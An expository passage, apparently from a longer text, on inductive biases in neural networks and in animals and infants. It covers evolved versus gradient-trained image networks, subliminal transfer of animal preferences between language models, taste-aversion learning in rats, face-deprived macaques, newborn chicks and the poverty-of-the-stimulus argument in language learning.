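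A weakly represented feature can still control what a network does. Researchers found the direction in which a network's vectors differed when the hard feature was present, then shifted the vectors along it. This changed the network's answers about the hard feature without affecting its answers about the easy one. Changing its answers about the easy feature took a much larger shift. The network represents both features by the causal test of representation.

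Similarity scores can therefore be misleading. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature with networks trained on only one. By a standard similarity score, the networks that computed both were very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. A shared preference for easy features might thus make networks seem to converge when their computations differ.

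### Two networks that draw the same skull

On Picbreeder, an experimental website, visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more from a set of 15 as the parents of the next generation. A small neural network drew each picture, computing the colour of each point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the weights and wiring of the chosen networks. Over many generations, visitors bred abstract patterns into recognizable butterflies, apples and a skull.

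*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the skull network with one trained by gradient descent. The team first rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered network that performed the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical. Since one picture covers every possible input, the team could draw each unit's response to all inputs as a picture and see how each network built up its output.

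In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from the early layers onwards, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, which become symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it smeared or broke up the whole skull.

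Kumar and colleagues found what they call a fractured entangled representation in the trained network. It is fractured because the network uses separate machinery for things that could share it, such as the two sides of a face. It is entangled because changing one aspect of the picture also disturbs unrelated aspects. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The team tested whether the trained network has a well-organized code that is hidden, like the rotated code for the lamp and the ball. They examined the directions in which the units' responses varied most, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, while the evolved one still produced meaningful variations.

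They attribute much of the difference to the order in which features appeared. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, and a face with eyes and a mouth came before anything like a skull. The final network inherited these regularities. Gradient descent fitted its network directly to the finished picture, without having to find symmetry first.

Human taste probably played a part as well. Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people making choices along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. People tend to find symmetry attractive, so visitors may have kept symmetrical pictures long before they knew what the pictures would become. If so, the networks owe their organization partly to the visitors' interest, in James's sense of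 the word.

The comparison covers only three pictures in detail, and each network takes just three varying inputs. The skull is one of the most successful of the thousands of pictures made by visitors to the site. The team published all the effects of changing the weights and tried to show typical ones, but selected those that presented each network at its best. Each trained network also learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might represent their symmetry in a unified way, though it might also become more fractured.

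GPT-3's counting errors are indirect evidence about the methods large language models use. It correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but each time it was asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten. This suggests that it used different methods to count stationery and birds. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but its correct answers could come from one method or from enough separate ones to cover more cases.

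Later experiments weaken the case that gradient descent is the sole cause. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of the evolved networks but replaced their other weights with random ones. Gradient descent then produced partly organized networks, with many symmetrical patterns. They also started from fully connected networks and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining units more orderly.

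To score the results, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used a model that can interpret images to judge whether the picture still showed the intended object. Three standard methods of removing the same number of weights scored zero, so which connections remained mattered more than how many. Each picture also had its own best number of layers, and the score dropped quickly for shallower and deeper networks.

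Changing the training objective can also help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. The first network drew nearly the same butterfly as a network trained the usual way, but its internal patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

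They then applied the method to division in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. An ordinary network fitted its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps, but solved almost none of the remaining problems until about 79,000 steps. Researchers call such delayed success grokking. The ordinary runs already included a preference for small weights, which can keep changing a network after it fits the training data. Adding the reward for compressible activity cut the number of steps needed to solve the remaining problems by a factor of about 12. This count excludes training the second network, so the saving in computation would be smaller. Ordinary training could also reach a solution that works on new problems, but the added preference helped training reach it sooner.

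### Single neurons

Some individual units, or neurons, in large networks are hard to interpret, as we might expect if gradient descent usually produced entangled representations. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured and entangled circuits may cause such mixtures.

Recent work suggests that these mixtures are less common than many researchers thought. In late 2026, Nick Cammarata and researchers at Anthropic separately reported that single neurons are mostly interpretable.

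These findings fit an earlier result in Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Researchers often train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They do so because they expect these features to be easier to interpret than neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give an equally sparse description.

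Interpretable neurons are also a sign of a built-in preference. If a network's code could be rotated without changing its results, there would be no particular reason for concepts to line up with single neurons. But each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the code would change the results. The architecture therefore probably favours some codes over others that carry the same information.

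The findings are stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. A network could have one neuron that helps count only bricks and another that helps count only apples. Both would be easy to interpret, but the network would still lack a single way of counting. Sheppard and colleagues make the related point that interpretability research mostly describes representations without evaluating how good they are. To tell whether a large model is fractured, researchers would need to know whether different neurons do the same job in different contexts.

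### Learning a preference from numbers

Starting weights can also affect what a network learns from data that seem unrelated to it. In subliminal learning, one language model, the student, picks up a preference from the output of another, the teacher, although the output never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in experiments described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Cloud's team told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They removed everything except numbers from the output and used it to fine-tune (further train) an already trained student. The student became more likely to choose cats when asked to name its favourite animal.

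The two-weight learner shows how this can happen. Suppose w₁ + 2·w₂ determines which numbers a model writes and w₂ alone determines how much it favours cats. A teacher starts at (0, 0), and training on cats moves it to (0, 1), so its number output rises from 0 to 2. A student that also starts at (0, 0) learns by gradient descent to match this output and ends at (0.4, 0.8). Its preference for cats rises from 0 to 0.8, although it trained only on numbers. But a student that starts at (5, 0) has a number output of 5. Matching the teacher moves it to (4.4, −1.2), so its preference for cats falls.

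A more general version of the argument applies when teacher and student start from the same weights and the changes are small. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let g be the gradient of the output for a particular input, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. The teacher's output changes by about g · d. If the student reduces the squared difference between their outputs, its first step is in the direction of Σ (g · d)·g, where the sum runs over the training inputs. The product of this direction with d is

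Σ (g · d)²,

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't guarantee that a particular preference will transfer, and it says nothing about students with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights, so a shared start seemed to be necessary.

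Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this using two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose variants differ in known ways. For example, some Pythia models have the same starting weights but read their training text in a different order. They trained each teacher to favour an animal, then fine-tuned students on numbers it generated. They also trained control students on numbers from the same model without the preference. The table covers only the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gain is the student's probability minus its matched control's, in percentage points.

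| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
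| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was more common than chance in every row, so models don't need to share starting weights for it to occur. Sharing them clearly helps in Pythia, but most of the effect is lost when models share nothing else. This makes sense because students train on the numbers only after their initial training, and by then two models trained on the same text in a different order have diverged. In OLMo, sharing starting weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing, and sharing the training text helped slightly more. The two tests differ slightly, since the OLMo models were trained on different text and the Pythia models on the same text in a different order.

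The medians make transfer between different models look more reliable than it is, because they leave out the runs that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest such transfer often came after long training on numbers, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

Some of the preference depends on how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' numbers with random ones, drawn so that each number was as common as it had been at the start of the teacher's sequences. These random numbers produced between 40% and 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only between 5% and 36% in OLMo. The same frequencies have very different effects on different students.

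What a student learns also depends on how the model relates one preference to another. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities and measured how the students' probabilities changed for 30 answers. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In about 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own preference, and related answers generally gained more than unrelated ones. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, so these experiments can't show whether the pattern would hold between models that organize colours differently.

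Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on the method of fine-tuning. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a limited correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA.

Training adjusts only the narrow matrices B and A. Their shared dimension r, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α controls its size. In Qwen, a language model with about seven billion weights, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared when the team adjusted all of the model's weights.

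How often a student chose wolves also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen chose wolves about 9% of the time. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, a student chose them 50% of the time with the same prompt as in fine-tuning, but only 13% of the time with an empty prompt.

But Tang and colleagues found that a preference could transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, so LoRA is not necessary either. They needed much larger steps than with Adam, and a researcher who tried only the usual step size might have missed the effect. Their model was less than a fortieth the size of Qwen, so full fine-tuning may still prevent transfer in larger models, as Nief and colleagues' results suggest.

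## Innate learning biases in animals and infants

Researchers can control what an animal experiences from birth and look for anything in its behaviour or brain that the experience doesn't explain. They can't set the starting state of its brain, as engineers can when they train two networks on the same data from different starting weights and compare the results. Whatever experience doesn't explain could take several forms. Innate content is a state that represents something specific, such as the look of a face, before the animal has encountered it. An innate learning rule determines how experience changes the brain, and may apply to all subjects or only a few. An animal can also have inborn interests.

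### Taste, illness and shock

Learning theorists of the early 1960s widely assumed that the same laws of association held for any animal and any pair of events. *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) tested this assumption with rats drinking from a spout. Each time a rat licked the spout, it tasted saccharin and set off lights and noise. Some rats then became ill from a toxin or X-rays, and others received an electric shock. After several pairings, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the lights and noise. The rats that had been made ill avoided the taste but not the lights and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

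Every rat met the taste exactly as often as the lights and noise, and at the same moments. By Spencer's law, both should have become equally linked to whatever followed. A defender of the law could reply that some cues are more noticeable than others and some consequences more severe. Suppose that the strength of a new association is

V = a × b,

where a measures how noticeable the cue is and b how severe the consequence is. If taste produces the stronger association when illness follows, a must be larger for taste than for lights and noise. Taste should then also win when shock follows, but it lost. No values of a and b can produce this reversal, so we need a third factor that depends on the particular pair of events. That factor is an inductive bias, because the rat's experience fits either cue as the cause equally well.

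The original experiment had no control groups. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) describes how later researchers addressed this. One objection was that illness might make rats briefly more sensitive to tastes, and shock might make them more sensitive to sights and sounds. The effect would then come from a temporary change in what the rats attended to, rather than a bias toward associating tastes with illness and sights and sounds with shock. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that such changes do occur but wear off within hours. They then ran an experiment with a single pairing, in which every trained rat received both the illness and the shock on different days, and tested the rats four days after the second treatment.

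| Cue on day 1 | What followed it | Treatment on day 2 | Result on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light | Shock | Illness | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Baseline |
| Taste | Illness | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Taste | Shock | Illness | No sign of learning |
| Taste | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Baseline |

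Adult rats might still have learned the bias, since what an animal eats usually predicts how its stomach feels better than what it sees or hears does. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested rat pups one day after birth. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used a cardboard floor in place of the lights and noise. Illness made the pups avoid the taste of saccharin but not the cardboard, and shock made them avoid the cardboard but not the saccharin. The pups had had little time to learn which kinds of event go together, although the test doesn't rule out learning in the womb.

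The rats inherit a learning rule specialized for certain kinds of cue and consequence, not knowledge that a particular food is bad, since the untrained rats showed no such aversion to saccharin. Such a rule would count as nativist structure on Margolis and Laurence's definition. It favors some associations without excluding others, because rats can learn to connect taste with shock under very different conditions. The rule is also incomplete at birth. Adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, but the one-day-old pups learned the connection only if the injection followed the taste immediately.

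Domjan notes that researchers have published about 3,000 reports on taste aversion, but fewer than a dozen test each cue with each consequence. Only that comparison can distinguish a bias toward associating particular cues with particular consequences from a general sensitivity to taste. Garcia (1981) later recalled one of these experiments, in which his team replaced the lights and noise with the size of food pellets and found the same reversal.

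### Auditory cortex with visual input

The ferrets whose visual signals went to the auditory cortex provide evidence for a much more general learning rule. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) measured how closely this rewired cortex resembled ordinary visual cortex. In visual cortex, neighbouring cells usually respond best to lines of similar orientation. At some points, called pinwheels, cells preferring all orientations are arranged around a shared centre.

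The rewired cortex had pinwheels too, and its cells were as selective for orientation as those in visual cortex. But its map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. The wiring within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one point marked about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in rewired cortex were larger and less regularly spaced than those in visual cortex.

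The team operated one day after birth, before nerve fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, had grown into the cortex. The cells' selectivity for lines therefore can't depend on anything found only in visual cortex. The simplest explanation is that auditory and visual cortex use similar learning rules and develop differently because their inputs differ. Some of the map's untidiness may also come from the input, as well as from any innate plan of the auditory cortex, because the rewired area received most of its signals from a different type of retinal cell.

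### Monkeys raised without faces

Faces are a better candidate for innate content, because recognizing them matters to social animals. Adult humans and macaques have patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, in much the same places in every individual. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues scanned macaques from the age of one month and found that the patches emerge during the first year (*Development of the macaque face-patch system*, 2017). The patches could emerge because the monkeys see faces or because an innate system matures.

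*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised without seeing faces, apart from some pictures in later tests. The carers wore welders' masks, played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. Four control monkeys grew up with other monkeys.

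By 200 days of age, the control monkeys all had clear face patches. In the deprived monkeys, the team found only weak, inconsistent face responses or none, but the patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places. The region that normally contains face patches had an average of 311 cubic millimetres of hand-selective tissue in the deprived monkeys, compared with 202 in the controls. In the deprived monkeys, this region still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

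Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that showed both faces and hands. All four controls looked more at faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at hands. The controls preferred faces well before their face patches appeared, so the patches can't explain the preference.

The team proposes that the innate part is a map of the retina, which covers the visual cortex from birth. Some parts of the map represent the centre of gaze and others the edges of the visual field. Young monkeys learn that faces matter and look straight at them, so faces repeatedly activate the parts that represent the centre. Cells there become selective for faces through the same kind of activity-dependent learning as elsewhere in the cortex. This would explain why face patches form in the same places in different monkeys without an innate template of a face. It could also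 explain why literate people have a patch for written words in a consistent place, though it can hardly have evolved for reading. If the proposal is right, interest shapes the cortex by changing which visual input reaches each part of it.

A nativist can reply that an innate face system was present at birth and deteriorated from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues could not test this fully, because they didn't show the deprived monkeys any pictures of faces until they were 90 days old. The review *Face processing in animal models* cites Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after several months without seeing any. Arcaro and colleagues respond that this preference was not statistically significant in the deprived animals, but a small study can easily miss a real preference. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, human babies one to four days old show distinctive electrical responses to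 face-like patterns, apparently coming partly from the cortex. A crude innate preference for face-like patterns is compatible with the macaque results, as long as it can't produce face patches by itself.

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review that describes the same experiment, reports that the deprived monkeys later saw faces, but their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally reared monkeys. One explanation is a critical period, a stage of life when a certain kind of experience has a lasting effect that it won't have later. A critical period is an innate rule about when learning happens, and it could apply to faces without containing any information about them. It would also undermine the idea that enough shared experience makes all minds alike, because two animals could see the same number of faces and still differ if one saw its first face too late.

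### Chicks in controlled worlds

Chicks can walk and see within a day of hatching, so researchers can control everything the chicks see from the start. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a walking animal, even when the animal was a cat. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) found that chicks without visual experience also prefer things that move upwards, as only animate things consistently do.

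These preferences are better described as inborn interests than as knowledge of what a hen looks like, because they are so broad. They help the chick choose a suitable object for imprinting, the process by which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees early in life. A rough preference is enough because in most farmyards the moving thing nearby is the mother hen, and the chick can learn the details by looking at her.

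Justin Wood tested how much chicks can learn from a limited range of views of one object. Each of 35 chicks spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed this object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another, and measured which screen the chick stayed near. The chicks recognized their object from 11 new ranges of views. They did so even when the new view was less similar to the earlier views, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object was.

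This looks like strong evidence for innate knowledge of how objects change with viewpoint. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could recognise objects without such knowledge in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They built virtual copies of Wood's chambers, recorded 10,000 images from the viewpoint of an agent moving around each chamber, and used them to train convolutional networks by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. One such method, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image and different vectors to different images. A probe could then tell the two objects apart from new views in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 50% by chance.

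Architecture accounted for part of this success. Without training, a 10-layer network scored 60% and a 34-layer network scored 76%. Training with SimCLR raised the smaller network's score to 89% but the larger one's only to 80%. In these networks, built-in structure and learning could partly substitute for each other, so two learners may reach similar scores for different reasons.

The comparison with the chicks is not quite fair, because the probe learned from labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of views. It still did better than chance when it learned from only one range. But its success, like that of any probe, doesn't show that the networks would use the information as the chicks did.

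Chicks also need the right kind of experience. Pandey and colleagues review experiments in which chicks failed to develop normal object recognition if the object moved too fast or jerkily. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognized objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. These limits suggest a learning rule that depends on things changing slowly and smoothly, as solid objects usually do. Such a rule would reflect a general fact about the physical world without describing any particular object.

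### Brain imaging in infants

Researchers can't raise human babies in virtual chambers, but they can study babies' brains before the babies have seen very much. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants as the infants looked at pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts. They obtained usable data from 101 infants aged about two months and 44 aged about nine months. They left out faces because humans may have special mechanisms for them.

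For each age group, the team measured how similarly the brain responded to the two pictures in each pair. In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognize objects, this pattern of similarities already correlated with the adult pattern at 0.58 at two months, rising to 0.65 at nine months. Pictures from the same category produced similar responses even after the team controlled for colour, size and two measures of shape.

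The division between animals and other things correlated weakly with the brain's pattern of responses at two months (0.20) and more strongly at nine months (0.55) and in adults (0.66). At every age, the responses to a rubber duck grouped it with the animals. The division may therefore depend on whether something looks like an animal, which a learner could pick up from images without any concept of life.

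In two-month-old infants, the ventral cortex already distinguished categories, but a region on the side of the brain that helps adults recognize objects showed no reliable pattern. The ventral cortex comes later in the usual order of processing, so the brain did not develop in a simple sequence from basic features to complex ones.

O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with artificial networks. A network trained on images matched the infants' patterns better than an untrained one, whether or not its training used labels. Features that can be learned from images are therefore important in the infant brain by two months. However, evolution could have built in the same features because they are useful in the world the images show. The team leaves open whether infants learn them in two months or have them from birth. Scanning newborns would be more informative, but a difference between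 newborns and two-month-olds could still come from maturation rather than learning.

### Networks trained on what children see

Researchers can also investigate what infants could learn by training a network on something close to their visual experience. Pandey and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks trained on video from cameras worn on young children's heads learned to recognize objects and to separate them from their surroundings. The networks' internal activity also predicted responses in several areas of visual cortex. O'Doherty and colleagues cite a result showing that video from an infant's viewpoint has enough structure for a network to learn which words refer to which things.

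These studies weaken the argument that a child's visual experience is too poor for a general-purpose learner to learn from. But the camera records what the child turned towards, picked up and held still, so a network trained on the video benefits from the child's choices without having to make them. If inborn interests guided those choices, the data already reflect some of the child's innate structure.

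A general-purpose learner can also contain more assumptions than it seems to. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers, which lack the built-in assumptions about space that convolutional networks have. Before training, the transformers grouped objects by colour. After training on head-camera video from adults, all but the smallest grouped new objects by shape, as people tend to do. Training on simulated views from a chick's chamber had a similar effect, but not when the team restricted where the virtual chick could look or move.

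However, the training on adult video randomly altered the colours of 80% of the images and turned 20% grey, while teaching the network to treat different versions of a scene as alike. This discourages the network from using colour to identify things. The team later replaced these alterations with a simulated retina, which also helped the transformers learn about shape. Animals inherit their retinas, so this version makes the learner more realistic but doesn't remove the innate contribution.

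### Face and scene areas without special instructions

Adult human brains have an area that responds most to faces and another that responds most to scenes. One explanation is that each area learns under its own pressures, such as the need to identify people or to find one's way. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) found that a network trained only to tell individual images apart matched the organization of visual cortex as well as one trained on category labels. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) asked whether such networks also reproduce the detailed preferences of the face and scene areas.

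Researchers examined eight self-supervised networks and picked out the final-layer units that responded most to faces or to scenes, about 3 to 4% of the layer for each category. They measured responses to 40 types of picture in the networks and in 32 people. The average correlation between the networks' face units and the human face area was 0.73, and for scenes it was 0.93. The correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83 when faces were left out of the face comparison and scenes out of the scene comparison. As in the human areas, the face units responded more strongly to curved objects than to angular ones, and the scene units did the reverse.

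The face units also responded to animal faces and to objects that happen to look like faces. But they responded more to cartoon faces than to ordinary objects in only one of the eight networks, and more to eyes than to ordinary objects in only four, whereas the human face area responded strongly to both. The human scene area responds more to an empty room than to a group of furniture, but the scene units did not do so consistently. Janini and Cichy suggest this could be because only 0.2% of the training images showed empty rooms. Infants spend far more time looking at walls and ceilings.

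An untrained network had no units that consistently preferred faces or scenes, so the architecture alone did not produce them. This supports Arcaro and colleagues' view that face areas need no innate face template. But in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from a network's training data, and the network still developed face-selective units, though they were less specific to faces than usual. This network needed less experience than the monkeys did. The method may explain part of the difference, because a brain scan detects patches of similar cells and could miss face cells scattered among others. If it doesn't explain all of it, a monkey and a network deprived of the same category develop different representations of it.

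### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and others have argued from the size of the genome that most of the brain's wiring can't be innate in detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, which gives a total of about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, so a list that gave the target of every connection would need

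10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a similar list would need fewer than 60,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

The argument shows that the human genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, but the genome can still contain rules for producing them, just as a short computer program can print a very long string. A rule that connects each cell to its nearest neighbours in the next layer could specify billions of connections using little genetic information. The map of the retina in a newborn macaque's cortex probably depends partly on rules of this kind.

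The argument doesn't rule out innate content either, because useful content can be small. A crude face pattern, with dark patches for the eyes and mouth on a 10 by 10 grid of black or white squares, takes only 100 bits. The genome has room for thousands of such patterns, provided that development can turn them into connections. The rats' bias about taste and illness might take even less, since it concerns broad kinds of event rather than particular foods. But the genome can't contain a vast store of unrelated details, such as the appearance of every plant and animal a person might meet.

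The genome doesn't specify every connection in the brain, and learning need not determine all the rest. Chance can determine some of them as the brain grows, much as a random seed sets a neural network's starting weights, so even identical twins can be born with somewhat different brains.

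## Language learning as a test of innate bias

Language is a good place to test claims about innate structure in humans, because researchers can transcribe the words that children hear and train a network on them. Nativists' boldest claim is also about language. Since the 1960s, Chomsky has argued that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of biases specific to language that steers them towards some grammars and away from others.

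As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each child hears a different sample of sentences, and each sample fits many grammars that disagree about sentences the child hasn't heard. Yet children who grow up with the same language come to agree about which new sentences are grammatical, without much correction from adults. Chomsky concluded from this that they must share something besides their experience.

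### Two rules for asking a question

The standard example is the English yes/no question. We turn "The boy can read" into "Can the boy read?" by moving the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. A child could explain this by a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence or by one that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give the same result for nearly every question a child hears, but different results for "The boy who has talked can read". The main-clause rule gives "Can the boy who has talked read?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Has the boy who talked can read?", which no English speaker would say.

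The first-auxiliary rule is linear, since it uses only the order of the words. The main-clause rule is hierarchical and depends on how words group into phrases. It skips "has" because that word is inside the phrase "the boy who has talked".

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the nativist argument in steps. Applied to questions, it runs roughly as follows:

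1. A child has to choose among several rules that fit the sentences heard so far.
2. Those sentences include too few that count against the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably arrive at the main-clause rule anyway.
4. A learner without biases specific to language would have no dependable way to pick it out.
5. Children therefore have biases specific to language.

The third step has good support. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children under about four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children 80%. Most of the mistakes were still consistent with the hierarchy. A child might repeat the right auxiliary, as in "Can the boy who has talked can read?", but would hardly ever move the wrong one.

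The second step depends on what counts as too few. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children distinguish between the two rules. But sentences spoken to children average about five words, so a child who hears 10 million words hears about 2 million sentences, and up to 2,000 of them could distinguish the rules. Other constructions may also provide indirect evidence that English rules depend on phrases.

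The fourth step is the most disputed, and it is stronger than the argument needs. If the evidence leaves several rules open, the child must have some bias that favours the right one, but that bias need not be specific to language. A general tendency to organize things into parts within parts might favour the same rule.

### Gold's theorem

People sometimes cite a theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold as proof of the fourth step. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A teacher presents the sentences one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. The learner guesses a language after each one, and nobody tells it which strings are not sentences. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again.

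Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and even one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language consists of the sentences a, aa, aaa and so on, and take any learner that succeeds on every finite language. The teacher repeats a until the learner guesses that a is the only sentence, which it must eventually do in order to succeed on that language. The teacher then adds aa, and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses that there are exactly two. If the teacher continues like this forever, every sentence of the infinite language appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner could avoid this by guessing the infinite language after, say, five different sentences, but if the language has only those five, it will never see a sentence that shows the guess is wrong.

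The theorem shows that a learner needs some restriction on the languages it considers, or some further source of evidence, but not that the restriction must be specific to language. For example, a learner can identify any finite language by guessing that it contains exactly the sentences heard so far, and this strategy involves no knowledge of grammar.

Gold's teacher also watches the learner's guesses and chooses sentences that mislead it, which parents don't do. Suppose instead that sentences arrive at random, and that in the infinite language a has a probability of 1/2, aa of 1/4, aaa of 1/8 and so on. The probability of hearing a 20 times in a row is then 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, if the language is infinite, and 1 if a is its only sentence. The learner can therefore treat the absence of longer sentences as strong evidence against the infinite language, although nobody has told it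 that those sentences are wrong.

James Horning used this idea in 1969 to show that a learner could identify probabilistic versions of an important class of grammars from sentences alone. But random data help only if the learner knows something about the probabilities. If the longer sentences could be as rare as we like, no run of a would be long enough to rule them out. Dana Angluin proved in 1988 that random sampling gives no advantage to a learner that can assume nothing about the distribution. All these results also allow unlimited time, so we can't infer from them what a child could learn in five years.

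### Networks with a child's supply of words

Large language models have no built-in grammar, but they learn a great deal of syntax. When Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on nine kinds of contrast that nativists have thought hard to learn, including yes/no questions, it chose the grammatical sentence more than 90% of the time on each. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) notes that such models typically train on trillions of words. A child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by age five, and even one trillion is more than 16,000 times the higher figure.

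In the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the best system on language tasks in the 10-million-word track of the 2025 round learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid as it trained. The latest round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), extends the challenge beyond English.

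These models learn from about as many words as a child hears, but their experience is not quite like a child's. They may go through the text ten times, and *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first round's text resembled what children hear. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained two types of network only on speech that children had heard, about 8.5 million words of it. One type was the transformer, and the other was an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Both predicted the speech well. For statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the team then compared the probabilities that the networks gave to six possible questions. The networks most often favoured "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which sounds fine a few words at a time but makes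 no sense as a whole. They favoured the correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", less often than four of the five alternatives.

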